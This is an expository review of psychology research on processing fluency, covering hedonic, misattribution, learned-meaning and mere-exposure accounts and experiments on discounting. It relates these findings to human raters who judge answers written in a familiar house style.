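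People who have learned that easy texts tend to be good can misjudge texts in a setting where that no longer holds. Suppose that 70 percent of the easy texts a person has read were good, but only 40 percent of the hard ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the person starts reading texts of which half are good whether they are easy or hard, ease no longer predicts quality, but the person will keep favoring the easy ones until they learn otherwise from feedback. A rater who never finds out whether the answers they preferred were correct gets no such feedback, and may keep applying what they learned from human writing.

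Unkelbach and Greifeneder treat learning and lay theories as complementary ways of giving ease a meaning that work differently. A crime novel reader who only knows about false trails has to reason past the feeling that the suspect is guilty, whereas someone who has read hundreds of such novels immediately feels that the suspect is innocent. People can usually state a theory they are using, but they may not be able to describe what they have learned from feedback.

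The learned-meaning account's predictions depend on what people are told about the ease. If they learn that it comes from something outside the text, the prediction is the same as on the misattribution view. If they are told only that ease is a poor guide to quality, the habit they acquired from feedback may well outlast the advice. Contrary feedback should work better, and Unkelbach's training experiments, in which feedback taught people to judge easy statements false, suggest that it can even reverse the effect of ease. But the new meaning should be specific to the setting, so people who have learned that easy statements tend to be false should not conclude that easily read names belong to unknown people.

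Unkelbach and Greifeneder's model concerns what ease means, so they don't need to decide whether it is pleasant. But they point out that if it is, people should learn more readily to associate ease with good things than with bad ones.

Contrary feedback threatens the hedonic view less than it may seem to, because people can enjoy something and still judge it harshly. Reber and colleagues suggest that art experts enjoy how easy simple pictures are to take in but mark them down because they know what counts as good taste. Similarly, an experienced rater might enjoy reading a smooth answer and still give it a low score.

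### Where the accounts overlap

These accounts overlap. Schwarz helped develop both the feelings-as-information theory and the hedonic view, and the two are compatible. On the combined view, ease produces a mild pleasure, which people use as information, as they do other feelings, until they trace it to something irrelevant. People who overrate easy things are still misattributing a feeling, but that feeling is pleasure instead of a neutral sense of ease.

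Unkelbach and Greifeneder take their explanation of when people notice ease from Whittlesea and Williams. Winkielman and colleagues have added expectations, lay theories and goals to the hedonic view. Someone who wants a definite answer will welcome ease, whereas someone who enjoys ambiguous films may be disappointed by a plot that is easy to follow. People may even dislike an opponent's political message more because it is clear. These additions make the view more realistic but also harder to refute, since ease can now raise or lower a judgment depending on what people want. Brouillet (2026) proposes in *When Prediction Errors Become Beliefs* that a violated expectation changes what people believe only after they have reacted to it emotionally.

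Schwarz has also tried to reconcile the hedonic view with discrepancy attribution. Reber and colleagues report that he agrees with Whittlesea and Williams that people are more likely to notice ease when it is unexpected. But he thinks that when people expect ease, they usually expect it for a reason, which they can use to judge whether the ease is relevant. If they expect a picture to be easy to see because it has appeared ten times, they should ignore the ease when judging the picture. If they expect the ease because the picture is symmetrical, they should still use it, since symmetry is a property of the picture. This conjecture was still untested in 2004.

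House style is easy to read partly because the writing is clear and partly because of the rater's past reading. Recognizing the style brings both sources to mind, so on Schwarz's proposal the rater might discount all, some or none of that ease, depending on which source they think caused it.

The table lists each account's predictions, with misattribution for comparison. Some predictions follow from an account's assumptions but were never stated by its proponents, especially those in the last column, since apart from Unkelbach these researchers had little reason to discuss feedback. "Contrary feedback" means repeatedly learning that the easy items were the worse ones.

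| Account | People learn the source of the ease | People expect the ease | People receive contrary feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | They stop using ease if the source is irrelevant, and may overcorrect | Little change, unless they also know the reason for the ease | They may revise their lay theory and count ease against the item |
| Hedonic fluency | Liking persists if they explain only the ease, and falls if they explain the pleasure | Ease still pleases, though less than when it is a surprise | Judgments can change while the pleasure remains |
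| Exposure without inference (Zajonc) | No change | No change | Liking falls if exposure now has unpleasant consequences |
| Uncertainty reduction | Knowing about repetition does no harm and may increase liking | No loss of liking for things they recognize | Recognition still reduces uncertainty, but may no longer be welcome |
| Discrepancy attribution | A warning beforehand removes the surprise; one afterward changes what they credit it to | Little or no effect, and a negative one if the ease falls short | They still notice surprising ease, but may credit it to something else |
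| Learned meaning | They stop using ease if the source lies outside the item; otherwise the learned meaning persists | They are less likely to notice the ease | The effect of ease weakens or reverses, but only in that setting |

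## Is the feeling neutral, or pleasant from the start?

If ease is neutral until people explain it, it should strengthen whichever reaction they are looking for, but if it is pleasant from the start, it should strengthen only favorable ones. The difference matters for discounting because it determines whether people have to explain away the ease itself or the pleasure that comes with it.

### Asking the opposite question

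The best-known evidence that the feeling is neutral comes from a 1987 study by George Mandler, Yoshio Nakamura and Billie Van Zandt. They showed people shapes that the people could not later recognize, then had them choose between old and new shapes. Participants tended to choose the old shapes whether they were asked which shape they liked more, which was brighter or which was darker. An old shape can't be both brighter and darker than a new one, so the question seemed to determine the direction of the effect. Mandler and colleagues concluded that exposure only makes the mental representation of a shape more active, and that people relate this activation to any relevant judgment.

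Participants did not choose the old shapes as the ones they disliked more, which did not fit the idea that the feeling is neutral. Mandler and colleagues, quoted by Winkielman and Cacioppo, replied that disliking is a complex judgment that people often base on the absence of liking. On this reading, people asked what they dislike first work out what they like and then reverse the answer.

Seamon, McKenna and Binder also found in 1998 that exposure increased liking but not disliking. They could not replicate the results for brightness and darkness, according to Albrecht and Carbon's *The Fluency Amplification Model* (2014). Ease can still influence judgments other than liking, as the experiments on fame and clarity showed. But the strongest reason to call the feeling of ease neutral was that it seemed to push the same judgment in opposite directions, and that finding did not hold up.

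In the same year, *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz) reported three experiments with a total of 109 participants. The researchers made some pictures easier to see instead of repeating them. Participants judged a drawing prettier if a matching image came just before it. They rated high-contrast circles as prettier than low-contrast ones, or as less ugly when asked about ugliness. They also liked patterns more, and disliked them less, when the patterns stayed on the screen longer.

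A neutral feeling should have raised ratings of both prettiness and ugliness. Someone asked how ugly a clear circle is would notice the ease of seeing it and take that ease as a sign that the circle is rather ugly. But Mandler's reply applies here too. If people rate ugliness by rating prettiness and reversing the result, a neutral feeling would produce the same pattern.

The effect sizes that Albrecht and Carbon collected don't settle the matter. On a white background, contrast explained 75 percent of the variation in prettiness ratings but only 24 percent in ugliness ratings, and simple reversal should have made the two figures similar. But in the experiment with patterns, the effects on liking and disliking were similar. Albrecht and Carbon also point out that it is odd to ask how pretty a circle is. Participants may have guessed that they should go by contrast.

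### Activity in the smiling muscle

Winkielman and Cacioppo tried to avoid the problem of reversal. They asked some participants only about their negative reactions, on a scale from "no negative reaction" to "very negative reaction", so there was no liking scale to reverse. They also placed electrodes on the face to record activity in the cheek muscle people use to smile and the brow muscle they use to frown. This method, called facial electromyography, can detect reactions too slight to move the face. If ease is neutral and only changes how people answer questions, the muscles should not respond to it.

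In the first study, 16 students looked at 20 line drawings of ordinary objects. A matching or non-matching outline flashed for about 16 milliseconds before each drawing, and no student reported noticing the outlines. Matching outlines made the drawings easier to process. The eight students who rated their positive reactions on a four-point scale gave higher ratings after matching outlines (2.46 against 2.19) and showed more activity in the cheek muscle. Among the eight who rated their negative reactions, ease affected neither the ratings nor muscle activity.

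In the second study, 22 students saw each picture for 300 to 900 milliseconds and considered both kinds of reaction. The longer they saw a picture, the more they liked it and the more active the cheek muscle became, while the brow muscle's activity did not change. In both studies, the smiling response came within two seconds after the picture disappeared. The students did not rate the picture until 6 seconds after it in the first study and 15 seconds after it in the second, so they were probably not just smiling in preparation for a favorable answer.

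In exposure studies, however, people may smile faintly at a picture because they remember it, whether or not it is easy to process. This is a reasonable objection to a 2001 study by Eddie Harmon-Jones and John Allen, who found more activity in the cheek muscle when photographs were familiar. It is much weaker against Winkielman and Cacioppo's second study, in which people saw each picture only once and so had no earlier viewing to remember.

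The students who were looking for negative reactions did not smile, although ease should have pleased them too if it is pleasant in itself. Winkielman and Cacioppo suggest that people may need to monitor their feelings, and see them as relevant to the task, before the response appears. This is a concession to the misattribution view, because it means the question can influence the feeling as well as the answer. But with only eight people in the group, the study could easily have missed a small response.

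In *Exploring the Subjective Feeling of Fluency*, Forster and colleagues asked people to rate both the items they saw and their own feelings. When people felt more ease, they rated the items more positively but did not report feeling any better. They did report more arousal, which is closer to what the neutral accounts describe. Physiological measures showed only small signs of a positive reaction. If ease is pleasant, the pleasure seems too faint for people to report, though they may still attribute it to the item.

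### Blaming the music

Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, used discounting to test whether ease feels neutral or pleasant from the start. If ease is neutral and people credit it to an advertisement, they should stop favoring the advertisement once they can attribute the ease to something else. If they go by a pleasant feeling, they should stop only when they can attribute that feeling to something else.

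Their first experiment showed that repeated exposure had an effect, which they could then try to remove. Students read a five-page article about online education while banner advertisements rotated at the top of the screen. One advertisement, for a camera with the unfamiliar brand name Pretec, appeared 0, 5 or 20 times. Afterward, students were no better than chance at telling it from another advertisement. But the more often it had appeared, the sooner they could read the brand name as a blurred version gradually became clearer, taking an average of 9.0 seconds after no exposures, 8.3 after five and 7.9 after twenty. Positive reactions, on a nine-point scale, rose from 3.91 to 4.73 and 5.11, while negative reactions hardly changed.

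In the second experiment, 304 students read the same article while listening to soft meditation music through headphones. Before the students rated the advertisement, Fang and colleagues told one group that the music might make information easier to process, a second that it might produce various feelings, and a third only that it might influence their judgments. They asked these three groups to ignore the influence, and told a fourth group nothing about the music. The table gives the average attitude toward the advertisement on a nine-point scale.

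| What students heard about the music | Ad never shown | Ad shown five times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75 | 5.92 | +1.17 |
| It might influence judgments | 4.76 | 5.77 | +1.01 |
| It might make information easier to process | 4.81 | 4.72 | −0.09 |
| It might produce feelings | 4.83 | 4.74 | −0.09 |

Both specific explanations removed the effect completely, without making students overcorrect, but the general caution did not remove it. Ratings of the advertisement students had never seen stayed almost the same in all four groups, so the explanations did not simply make students harsher. Since students did not recognize the advertisement they had seen before, they could not have discounted the ease by remembering where it came from. A false explanation for the ease was enough to remove the effect, as the misattribution view predicts.

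Fang and colleagues conclude that the results rule out a purely cognitive account. They propose that ease produces a pleasant feeling, which then influences how people interpret the ease, so that removing either the feeling or the interpretation removes the effect. But the results are equally a problem for the simplest hedonic view, under which attributing the ease to something else should have made no difference. In Winkielman and Fazendeiro's experiment with background music, it made none. Fang and colleagues described the ease more fully and asked people to ignore it, which may be why their instructions removed the effect.

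The students may also not have separated ease from feelings. Those who heard that the music might produce "feelings" could well have counted a sense of ease as one. In the groups that heard nothing or only the general caution, students who had been shown the advertisement reported greater ease in processing it and better feelings from it than students who had not. Either specific explanation removed both differences. On this reading, the experiment shows that people can discount whatever exposure gave them, but it does not show whether that was ease or pleasure.

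People's reports of ignoring their feelings may also be a poor guide to how much they actually discount them. Students told to ignore their feelings rated how far they had done so at 5.47 on a nine-point scale. Students given only the general caution reported 5.18, which was not reliably lower, yet the exposure effect vanished in the first group and persisted in the second.

The most useful result for raters is that the general caution failed. Telling raters that "style may influence your scores" resembles that caution, whereas naming the ease or the feeling resembles the explanations that worked. Fang and colleagues warn, though, that their findings may apply only to advertisements that people barely attend to, so they may not hold for raters, who read the answers they score.

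### Ease as an amplifier

Albrecht and Carbon propose that ease strengthens whatever evaluation people would already make, so a pleasant picture becomes more pleasant when it is easy to see, and a repulsive one becomes more repulsive. Like Mandler, they treat ease itself as neutral, but they think the thing being judged, not the question, determines whether ease makes the judgment more positive or more negative. This would explain the earlier results without assuming that ease is itself pleasant, if the line drawings in those studies were mildly pleasant to begin with. They admit that this is less likely for circles and dot patterns.

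Some older findings pointed the same way. In 1972 Philip Brickman and colleagues found that repeated exposure made people like abstract paintings more if their first reaction was neutral or favorable, but less if it was unfavorable. Hedonic theorists replied that repetition also gives people more time to take in what is unpleasant about a thing, which can outweigh the pleasure of ease.

To test the idea without repeated exposure, Albrecht and Carbon chose 60 photographs ranging from very repulsive to very attractive. They showed 35 people a matching or nonmatching outline for 7 milliseconds before each photograph, then asked them to rate how the photograph affected them on a six-point scale. In a second experiment, with 39 people, they showed the outline for 100 milliseconds. If the hedonic theorists were right about unpleasant content, this longer glimpse should have made unpleasant pictures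 that were easy to process seem even worse.

| Photographs | Effect of a matching outline, 7 ms | Effect of a matching outline, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −0.08 | +0.03 |
| Mildly negative | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Neutral | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Mildly positive | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Very positive | +0.09 | +0.08 |

With the short outlines, ease reliably lowered ratings of the very negative pictures and raised ratings of both positive groups. With the long ones, it reliably affected only the very positive pictures. Albrecht and Carbon attribute the difference to discounting, because 28 of the 39 participants had noticed the longer outlines and so had an obvious explanation for the ease. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the second experiment could also be read as a failed replication of the first. It still showed a small overall rise in ratings, as the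 hedonic view predicts. All these effects are tiny, less than a tenth of a point.

Later tests suggest that both sides were partly right. In *The nature of processing fluency*, Landwehr and Eckmann (2020) ran two exploratory studies and three more as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. In all five studies, ease both made judgments more favorable and amplified them.

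Ease could both amplify people's reactions and add a little pleasure of its own. Suppose people rate things from −3 to +3, and ease multiplies each rating by 1.1 and then adds 0.2. A rating of +2 rises to 2.4, and a neutral rating rises to 0.2. A rating of −2 doesn't change, because the two effects cancel out, and a rating of −3 falls to −3.1. Ease would therefore seem purely pleasant in any experiment that used neutral or attractive pictures, as most did, because only things rated below −2 would look worse.

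Other researchers have found the same pattern with different materials. In a 2023 study summarized by the American Psychological Association, Zhou and Kawabata had people search for pictures of cats, which they tended to like, and spiders, which they did not. When the search was easy, people liked the cats more and the spiders less. *Processing Fluency Effects in Evaluative Conditioning (EC)*, a conference abstract, reports that two unpublished studies replicated the combination of lift and amplification for likes and dislikes that people acquired during the experiment. It also describes other unpublished work in which rating the items repeatedly weakened people's dislikes but not their likes, as one would expect if repetition made everything a little more pleasant.

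If amplification is right, smooth writing would help a good answer more than a bad one, and could even hurt an answer that the rater finds offensive or plainly wrong. However, participants in these studies did not judge long texts, and the quality of an answer is much harder to take in than the sight of a spider.

### Whether different kinds of ease act alike

If ease produced one general pleasure, any source of ease should make any judgment more favorable. Vogel and colleagues tested this by varying two kinds of ease at once. They had 264 people read trivia statements, then showed them new statements mixed with paraphrases of the old ones. A paraphrase repeats a sentence's meaning but not its look, so it is easier to understand but no easier to see. Half the statements had high contrast with the background and half had low. Some people judged whether each statement was true and others judged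 how pretty it looked, on six-point scales.

Repeating the content raised truth ratings from 4.09 to 4.52, while high contrast raised them only from 4.26 to 4.36. High contrast raised prettiness ratings from 3.44 to 4.44, but repetition had no effect on them. People judging prettiness might have stopped reading the statements, so in a second experiment 102 participants learned which judgment to make only after the statement had disappeared. The results were similar, though repetition now raised prettiness ratings slightly, from 3.38 to 3.54.

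People relied mainly on the kind of ease that suited the question, as Vogel and colleagues' view predicts. The researchers speculate that the small effects of the less suitable kind, such as the effect of repetition on prettiness, come from the pleasure of ease, while the large effects reflect a more reasoned use of it. The result for contrast is less convincing than it looks, since people may find faint text on a similarly colored background ugly for reasons unrelated to ease.

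Ease from an unrelated source can influence liking when there is no competing source of ease. Knight, Flavell and Mattys (2025), in *Sounds easy, looks nice*, had people listen for a brief change in the pitch of a tone while they watched a shape move across the screen. Noise made the tone harder to hear on some trials than on others, but the shapes were always equally easy to see. People liked a shape more if the tone that came with it was easy to hear. The effect persisted when a delay separated the sound and the shape, but it was less reliable when the shapes did not move.

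This is a clear case of misattribution, since how easily people hear a tone has nothing to do with a shape. Knight and colleagues asked only about liking, so the result does not show whether people misattributed pleasure or neutral ease. But it is evidence against a strict division between kinds of ease, and it suggests that a comfortable task could make raters slightly more generous toward every answer they score.

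### What a pleasant feeling would mean for discounting

The evidence suggests that the feeling is slightly pleasant rather than wholly neutral, but the pleasure is weak and does not explain all of fluency's effects. Hedonic theorists have moved somewhat toward this position. Winkielman and colleagues now describe ease as mainly a cognitive experience that often feels pleasant but whose meaning people still have to interpret.

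People can discount a pleasant feeling even when it arises without any inference. Angela Lee argued that the more spontaneous a pleasant reaction is, the less likely people are to correct for it. But in both experiments with background music, people stopped favoring the easy items once they could attribute their feelings to the music, just as the people in the odd little room stopped using their sadness to judge their lives.

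Amplification makes discounting harder to detect. If ease raises ratings of good answers and lowers ratings of very bad ones, a rater who discounts it should rate the good answers lower and the very bad ones higher. These changes might nearly cancel out in the average rating, even if the rater had stopped relying on ease. A researcher would have to compare easy and hard versions separately for good and bad answers to detect the discounting.

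## Liking for repeated things: does knowing about the repetition reduce it?

Fang and colleagues removed the exposure effect by giving people a false explanation, the background music. Bornstein and D'Agostino's attributional model predicts that telling people the true explanation, repetition, will also reduce their liking, while the uncertainty reduction account predicts that it will not. Three studies have tested these predictions by changing what people believed about the repetition. They found the same basic result, but the researchers drew opposite conclusions.

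### Why recognition seemed to reduce liking

In 1980, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed people polygons five times each, for one millisecond at a time. Participants later preferred the old polygons to new ones 60 percent of the time, but they could identify the old ones only 48 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004, *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*).

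Robert Bornstein pooled about 200 experiments in a 1989 meta-analysis. The mere exposure effect was considerably larger in the nine studies whose exposures were too brief to notice. It was smaller when exposures were longer or more numerous, or when people gave their ratings soon afterward, all of which make things easier to recognize. Because the meta-analysis compared different studies, Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992), in *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, compared unnoticed and noticeable exposures within one experiment. The effect was again larger for the unnoticed ones, which fitted their view that people correct for ease when they recognize its source.

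Boredom is another possible explanation, since seeing the same conspicuous items over and over is boring. Stafford and Grimes (2012), in *Memory enhances the Mere Exposure Effect*, point out that Bornstein himself first emphasized boredom and fatigue. Recognition may also have been better than it seemed. Chenier describes a 1986 study by Bonanno and Stillings in which people could not say which briefly shown items they remembered, but could say which felt familiar. They chose the old items as familiar about as often as they preferred them.

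Bornstein and D'Agostino's 1992 result has also failed to replicate. In 2007 Newell and Shanks found no exposure effect for unnoticed items, and a reliable effect for noticed items only when recognition was highest. They showed items 3 or 9 times, whereas Bornstein and D'Agostino had shown them 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. Chenier suggests that this wide range may have led the 1992 participants to think the study was about boredom and to give lower ratings to the items they had seen most.

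In all these studies, recognition varied along with other things, such as how long people saw the items. A better test changes what people believe about the exposures without changing the exposures themselves.

### Telling people that everything is old

Chenier describes in detail two such experiments, which Bornstein and D'Agostino ran in 1994. Participants saw a series of items, then rated how much they liked each item in a mix of those items and new ones. Before the ratings, the researchers told one group that all the items they would rate had appeared in the series, told another that none had, and told a third nothing.

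In the first experiment, the exposures were too brief to notice. The group told that the items were old rated both old and new items lower than the other two groups did. Bornstein and D'Agostino took this to mean that participants were correcting for the suspected influence of the exposures. But they acknowledged that participants may have treated what they were told as a hint that they ought to find the items dull. Psychologists call such a cue, which leads participants to give the answers they think the researchers want, a demand characteristic.

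The result is weak evidence of discounting because ratings fell for both old and new items, whereas discounting should narrow the gap between them. Participants could have had no idea which items were old and so lowered every rating by the same amount, but that correction would not show that ease had been raising the ratings.

In the second experiment, participants saw the items for long enough to notice them. This time the statements affected liking only for the old items. The group told that everything was old liked these least, the group told nothing liked them more, and the group told that everything was new liked them most. As a result, the group told that everything was old did not prefer old items to new ones, but the other two groups did.

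The effect of the statement depended on the kind of item, a pattern called an interaction. This is stronger evidence than the first result because participants had been told that every item was old. If they had taken this as a hint that the items were dull, they should have rated everything lower. They gave lower ratings only to the items that really were old, so they must have responded to something that set those items apart, and the obvious candidate is the ease left by the earlier exposure. The worked example about good writing showed the same pattern, since learning about the second cause changed the judgment of easy text but not of hard text.

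Old items are also more familiar than new ones, and Chenier bases a rival explanation on this. People may normally like an item better if it seems familiar. If they hear that everything on the list is old, familiarity no longer seems useful for telling the items apart, so they may rate them on something else, such as simplicity. The first five items on the rating list were actually new, which may also have convinced participants that they would not be able to recognize much.

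The group told that everything was new may have had the opposite experience. The researchers had also told them that the items would be similar to the earlier ones, which may have encouraged them to look for resemblances. Or they may have doubted the researchers and enjoyed catching them out.

Chenier offers these explanations after the fact, and the experiment did not test them. The first is also closer to the attributional model than Chenier allows, because people who stop using familiarity when they have heard that everything is old are still discounting familiarity, if not ease.

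### The same result with new items rising

Lee (1994), in *The Mere Exposure Effect*, used a similar design with visible patterns. She told one group that they had seen all the patterns before and another that they had seen none. Like Bornstein and D'Agostino, she found a smaller gap in liking between old and new patterns in the group that believed everything was old. But in her study the two groups liked the old patterns equally. The gap was smaller because that group rated the new patterns higher, although this difference was only marginally significant.

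The attributional model does not predict this. If participants had traced the ease of processing the old patterns to the exposures, they should have liked those patterns less. Lee concluded that knowing about an exposure does not reduce liking and may even increase it. She thought that people who believed they had seen the new patterns had a vague sense of recognizing them, which made them less uncertain and more favorable.

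If, as Lee argued, believing that a pattern is old makes people like it more, liking for the old patterns should have risen too. She suggested that it didn't because the exposures had already reduced uncertainty about these patterns as far as possible. That may be true, but it means her account would have fitted either result.

In a passage that Stafford and Grimes quote, Lee also argued that telling people whether they have seen something in itself reduces their uncertainty. This cannot explain the difference between her two groups, since she gave both that information. The explanation therefore depends on the false sense of recognition.

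### Changing the list instead of the instructions

Chenier thought both studies were too heavy-handed. A person who is told that every item is old, then sees one that is plainly new, may be reacting to the contradiction. Chenier therefore let participants form their own beliefs by making the items they rated either mostly old or mostly new.

Chenier made 20 sets of nine-dot patterns. Each set had a random pattern, called the prototype, and 15 distorted versions of it with the dots moved slightly. Forty students went through ten rounds. In each round, they saw the 15 distorted versions from one set for a second each, then rated six patterns on a nine-point scale.

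For 20 of the students, four of the six patterns were distorted versions they had just seen, while for the other 20 these four came from sets they had not seen. For everyone, the remaining two patterns were a prototype from the set they had just watched, which counted as old, and a prototype from an unfamiliar set. The results used only these two patterns.

| Most of the rated patterns were | Old prototype | New prototype | Gap |
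|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.88 | 5.59 | 0.29 |
| New | 5.88 | 5.08 | 0.80 |

The gap in liking between old and new patterns was reliably smaller when most of the patterns were old. As in Lee's study, both groups liked the old patterns equally, and the difference came from the new patterns, but the rise in liking for these from 5.08 to 5.59 was again only marginally significant (p < .09). Chenier concluded that the attributional model was no longer viable.

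That conclusion is too strong for 20 students per group. The standard deviations Chenier reports give a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.6 points for the difference between the groups in liking for the old prototype, so liking could have fallen by half a point without the study detecting it. The rise for the new prototype could be anything from slightly below zero to about 1.1 points. The estimate of the gap between the prototypes is more precise because each student rated both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gap narrowed, but it does not reliably show which ratings changed.

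The experiment also has problems that a larger sample would not solve. The students had never seen the "old" prototype, only distorted versions of it, so the experiment tested liking for a familiar type of pattern more than liking for a repeated one. Chenier did not ask the students whether they thought most of the patterns were old, so the change in their beliefs is an assumption.

Changing the list also changes how much each item stands out. A new pattern stands out among five familiar ones, and Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argue in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* that people like things more when those things stand out. They collected results from earlier experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for these characters was 0.77 when other characters in the series had appeared three times, but 0.20 when others had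 appeared 81 times.

Differences between the experiments could explain those figures, but Mrkva and Van Boven also varied relative and absolute exposure separately in their own experiment. Participants liked characters more when those characters appeared often compared with the others, while the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect.

The new prototype could therefore have been rated higher because it was the odd one out, whatever the students believed about the exposures. This explanation is also incomplete, because the old prototype was the odd one out when most of the patterns were new and should have been rated higher in that group, but its rating was 5.88 in both groups.

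### Which ratings moved

All three studies found a smaller gap in liking between old and new items when people believed, or had reason to believe, that the items were old, but their explanations differ. In Bornstein and D'Agostino's second experiment, liking for the old items fell, whereas in the studies by Lee and Chenier, liking for the new items rose. Lee and Chenier treat this difference as decisive, but it may not be.

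Suppose people rate old items 6 and new ones 5. They are then told that every item is old, so they discount the ease of processing and lower their ratings of the old items to 5.5. If being told this also relaxes them and raises all their ratings by half a point, the old items return to 6 and the new ones rise to 5.5. These ratings fit Lee's pattern, even though discounting narrowed the gap between old and new items from 1 point to half a point.

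Lee's account could also produce the pattern that Bornstein and D'Agostino found. Suppose being told that the items are old raises only the new items' ratings, from 5 to 5.5, and leaves the old items at 6. If people also take it as a hint that the list is dull and rate everything half a point lower, the old items fall to 5.5 and the new ones return to 5. Such a general drop can happen, since in Bornstein and D'Agostino's first experiment the group told that everything was old rated both kinds of item lower.

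A control group that heard the same statement without having seen any of the items could settle the matter, because its ratings would show how much the statement alone shifts judgments. Fang and colleagues included such groups in their experiment with music, and ratings fell only for the repeated advertisement. This is better evidence for discounting than any of the three studies provides, but it does not show what people do when they learn about the repetition itself.

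When raters choose between two answers, it matters little which answer's rating changes, because the choice depends on the difference between the two ratings. It matters more when raters score answers one at a time. On Lee's account, reminding raters that they have read the model's answers before might raise their scores for an unfamiliar style and leave their scores for the model's familiar style unchanged.

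### Evidence from people who recognize the items themselves

Outside such experiments, people have to notice repetition for themselves. If the attributional model is right, they should like repeated things less when they recognize them. Chenier reviewed studies that had asked about both recognition and liking, and concluded that the results fitted uncertainty reduction better than the attributional model.

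Stafford and Grimes tested this in a lecture hall by putting ten unfamiliar brand logos in the corner of the slides for an introductory psychology course. Each logo appeared nine times over three lectures, for an average of about two minutes in total. Three days after the last of these lectures, 230 students saw each logo beside a new one. They chose the one they preferred and, in a separate block of questions, the one they remembered. Believing they had seen a logo made students more likely to prefer it, even when they were mistaken.

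This result fits poorly with the attributional model, but it does not show that recognition caused the preference. The students may have assumed they had seen a logo because they liked it, or they may have based both answers on the same feeling of ease. That could also explain why they tended to prefer logos they mistakenly thought they had seen. To show that knowing about the repetition raises liking, researchers would have to vary what participants know about it, as the three earlier studies tried to do.

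Lee later reported in *The Mere Exposure Effect* (2001) that earlier exposure, a sense of familiarity, and confidence all increased liking. Her second experiment compared liking with a judgment of fact. As Fang and colleagues describe it, participants counted the triangles in abstract patterns that appeared up to six times. They then saw the patterns in pairs and chose either the one they liked more or the one with more triangles.

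The more often a pattern had appeared, the more often people chose it as the one they liked. Their choices about triangles followed the same trend at fewer exposures, but not at six. Lee inferred that people had noticed the repetition and corrected for it when judging triangles, but not when choosing which pattern they liked. If so, misattribution might explain how repetition affects judgments of fact, but not how it affects preferences.

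Fang and colleagues suggest a simpler reason. Participants had counted triangles in the first part of the experiment, so a question about triangles was likely to remind them of it. The question about liking didn't remind them, so they may have been less likely to recognize the patterns when answering it. Ruling this out would require participants to be equally aware of the repetition whichever question they answered.

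Even the link between unnoticed exposure and liking is uncertain. *Exposure Is Not Enough* reports that in earlier studies, awareness sometimes strengthened the exposure effect and sometimes weakened it. Its own experiments found that keeping items out of awareness can abolish the effect.

Szpunar and colleagues obtained both results with different kinds of sound. In their first experiment, 50 people heard short, mechanical sequences of piano notes, some of them as many as 64 times. Thirty had to count the notes, while the other 20 heard the sequences quietly in one ear and followed a Stephen King story in the other.

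Among the people who counted, confidence that a sequence had appeared earlier rose from 1.72 on a seven-point scale for new sequences to 6.70 for those they had heard 64 times, but liking stayed between 3.72 and 3.85. The people who followed the story came to like the repeated sequences more.

The attributional model predicts this result, since only the listeners who knew about the repetition showed no increase in liking. But they had also spent the first part of the experiment counting notes in 168 dull sequences, and boredom could have canceled any gain from familiarity. When Szpunar and colleagues used recordings of real music, people who listened closely liked the pieces more after the first few hearings and less only after many. These listeners generally remembered the music better the more often they had heard it, so recognizing a piece did not stop them from liking it more.

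## Memory, truth, self-judgment and choice: experiments that supply another explanation

Researchers have also given people another explanation for feelings of ease or difficulty, to try to reduce the effect of those feelings on what people think they remember, what they believe, how they see themselves and whether they feel ready to choose. But in some of the best-known experiments, people were given an explanation for difficulty, whereas a rater who recognizes a house style has an explanation for ease.

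### Recalling one's own assertiveness

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Their experiments did not establish this, because people who recall examples easily usually recall more of them and may judge by the number instead. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991). They asked each of 40 students to describe 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. In earlier tests, most people had easily thought of eight or nine examples but struggled to get past ten.

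Students who described 6 assertive acts rated their assertiveness at 6.3 on a ten-point scale, against 5.2 for those who described 12. Students who described unassertive acts showed the reverse, rating themselves at 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. In both cases, those who listed more examples drew a weaker conclusion from them, presumably because they had struggled to find them. This pattern was only marginally significant, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 158 students. The researchers also checked whether students with long lists in that experiment had run out of good examples, and found that their last two were at least as extreme as the last two on the short lists.

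Schwarz and Clore (2003) describe using a similar strategy in their experiment in the odd little room. They designed the experiment to favor theories based on the content of memories as much as possible.

In the third assertiveness experiment, 78 female students listened to meditation music through headphones while they recalled their examples. The researchers told some that the music helps people remember times when they were assertive, and others that it helps people remember times when they felt insecure. To make this believable, the researchers had the students listen for 30 seconds and rate the music before starting. They also said that the music might take a while to work, because recall became difficult only after the first eight or nine examples, and an immediate effect could hardly explain that.

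A student who easily recalled six assertive acts could attribute the ease to music that supposedly helped with such memories. If the music supposedly brought back insecure memories instead, the ease should have seemed stronger evidence that the student was assertive. The table gives the average self-rating on a nine-point scale, where higher numbers mean more assertive.

| What students recalled | Music said to bring back assertive memories | Music said to bring back insecure memories |
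|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive acts | 3.9 (music explains the ease) | 5.6 (easy despite the music) |
| 12 assertive acts | 4.5 (hard despite the music) | 4.8 (music explains the difficulty) |
| 6 unassertive acts | 3.1 (easy despite the music) | 5.1 (music explains the ease) |
| 12 unassertive acts | 4.0 (music explains the difficulty) | 4.4 (hard despite the music) |

When six examples came easily despite the music, students who recalled assertive acts rated themselves 2.5 points higher than students who recalled unassertive ones, which is the augmentation result. When the music could explain the ease, students who recalled assertive acts rated themselves 1.2 points lower than the other group. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that students who discounted the ease also began to doubt that the acts were typical of them.

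The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it does not show how much of the 2.5-point gap came from augmentation rather than ordinary reliance on ease. The same gap was only 1.1 points in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, which suggests some augmentation, although the questions and scales differed.

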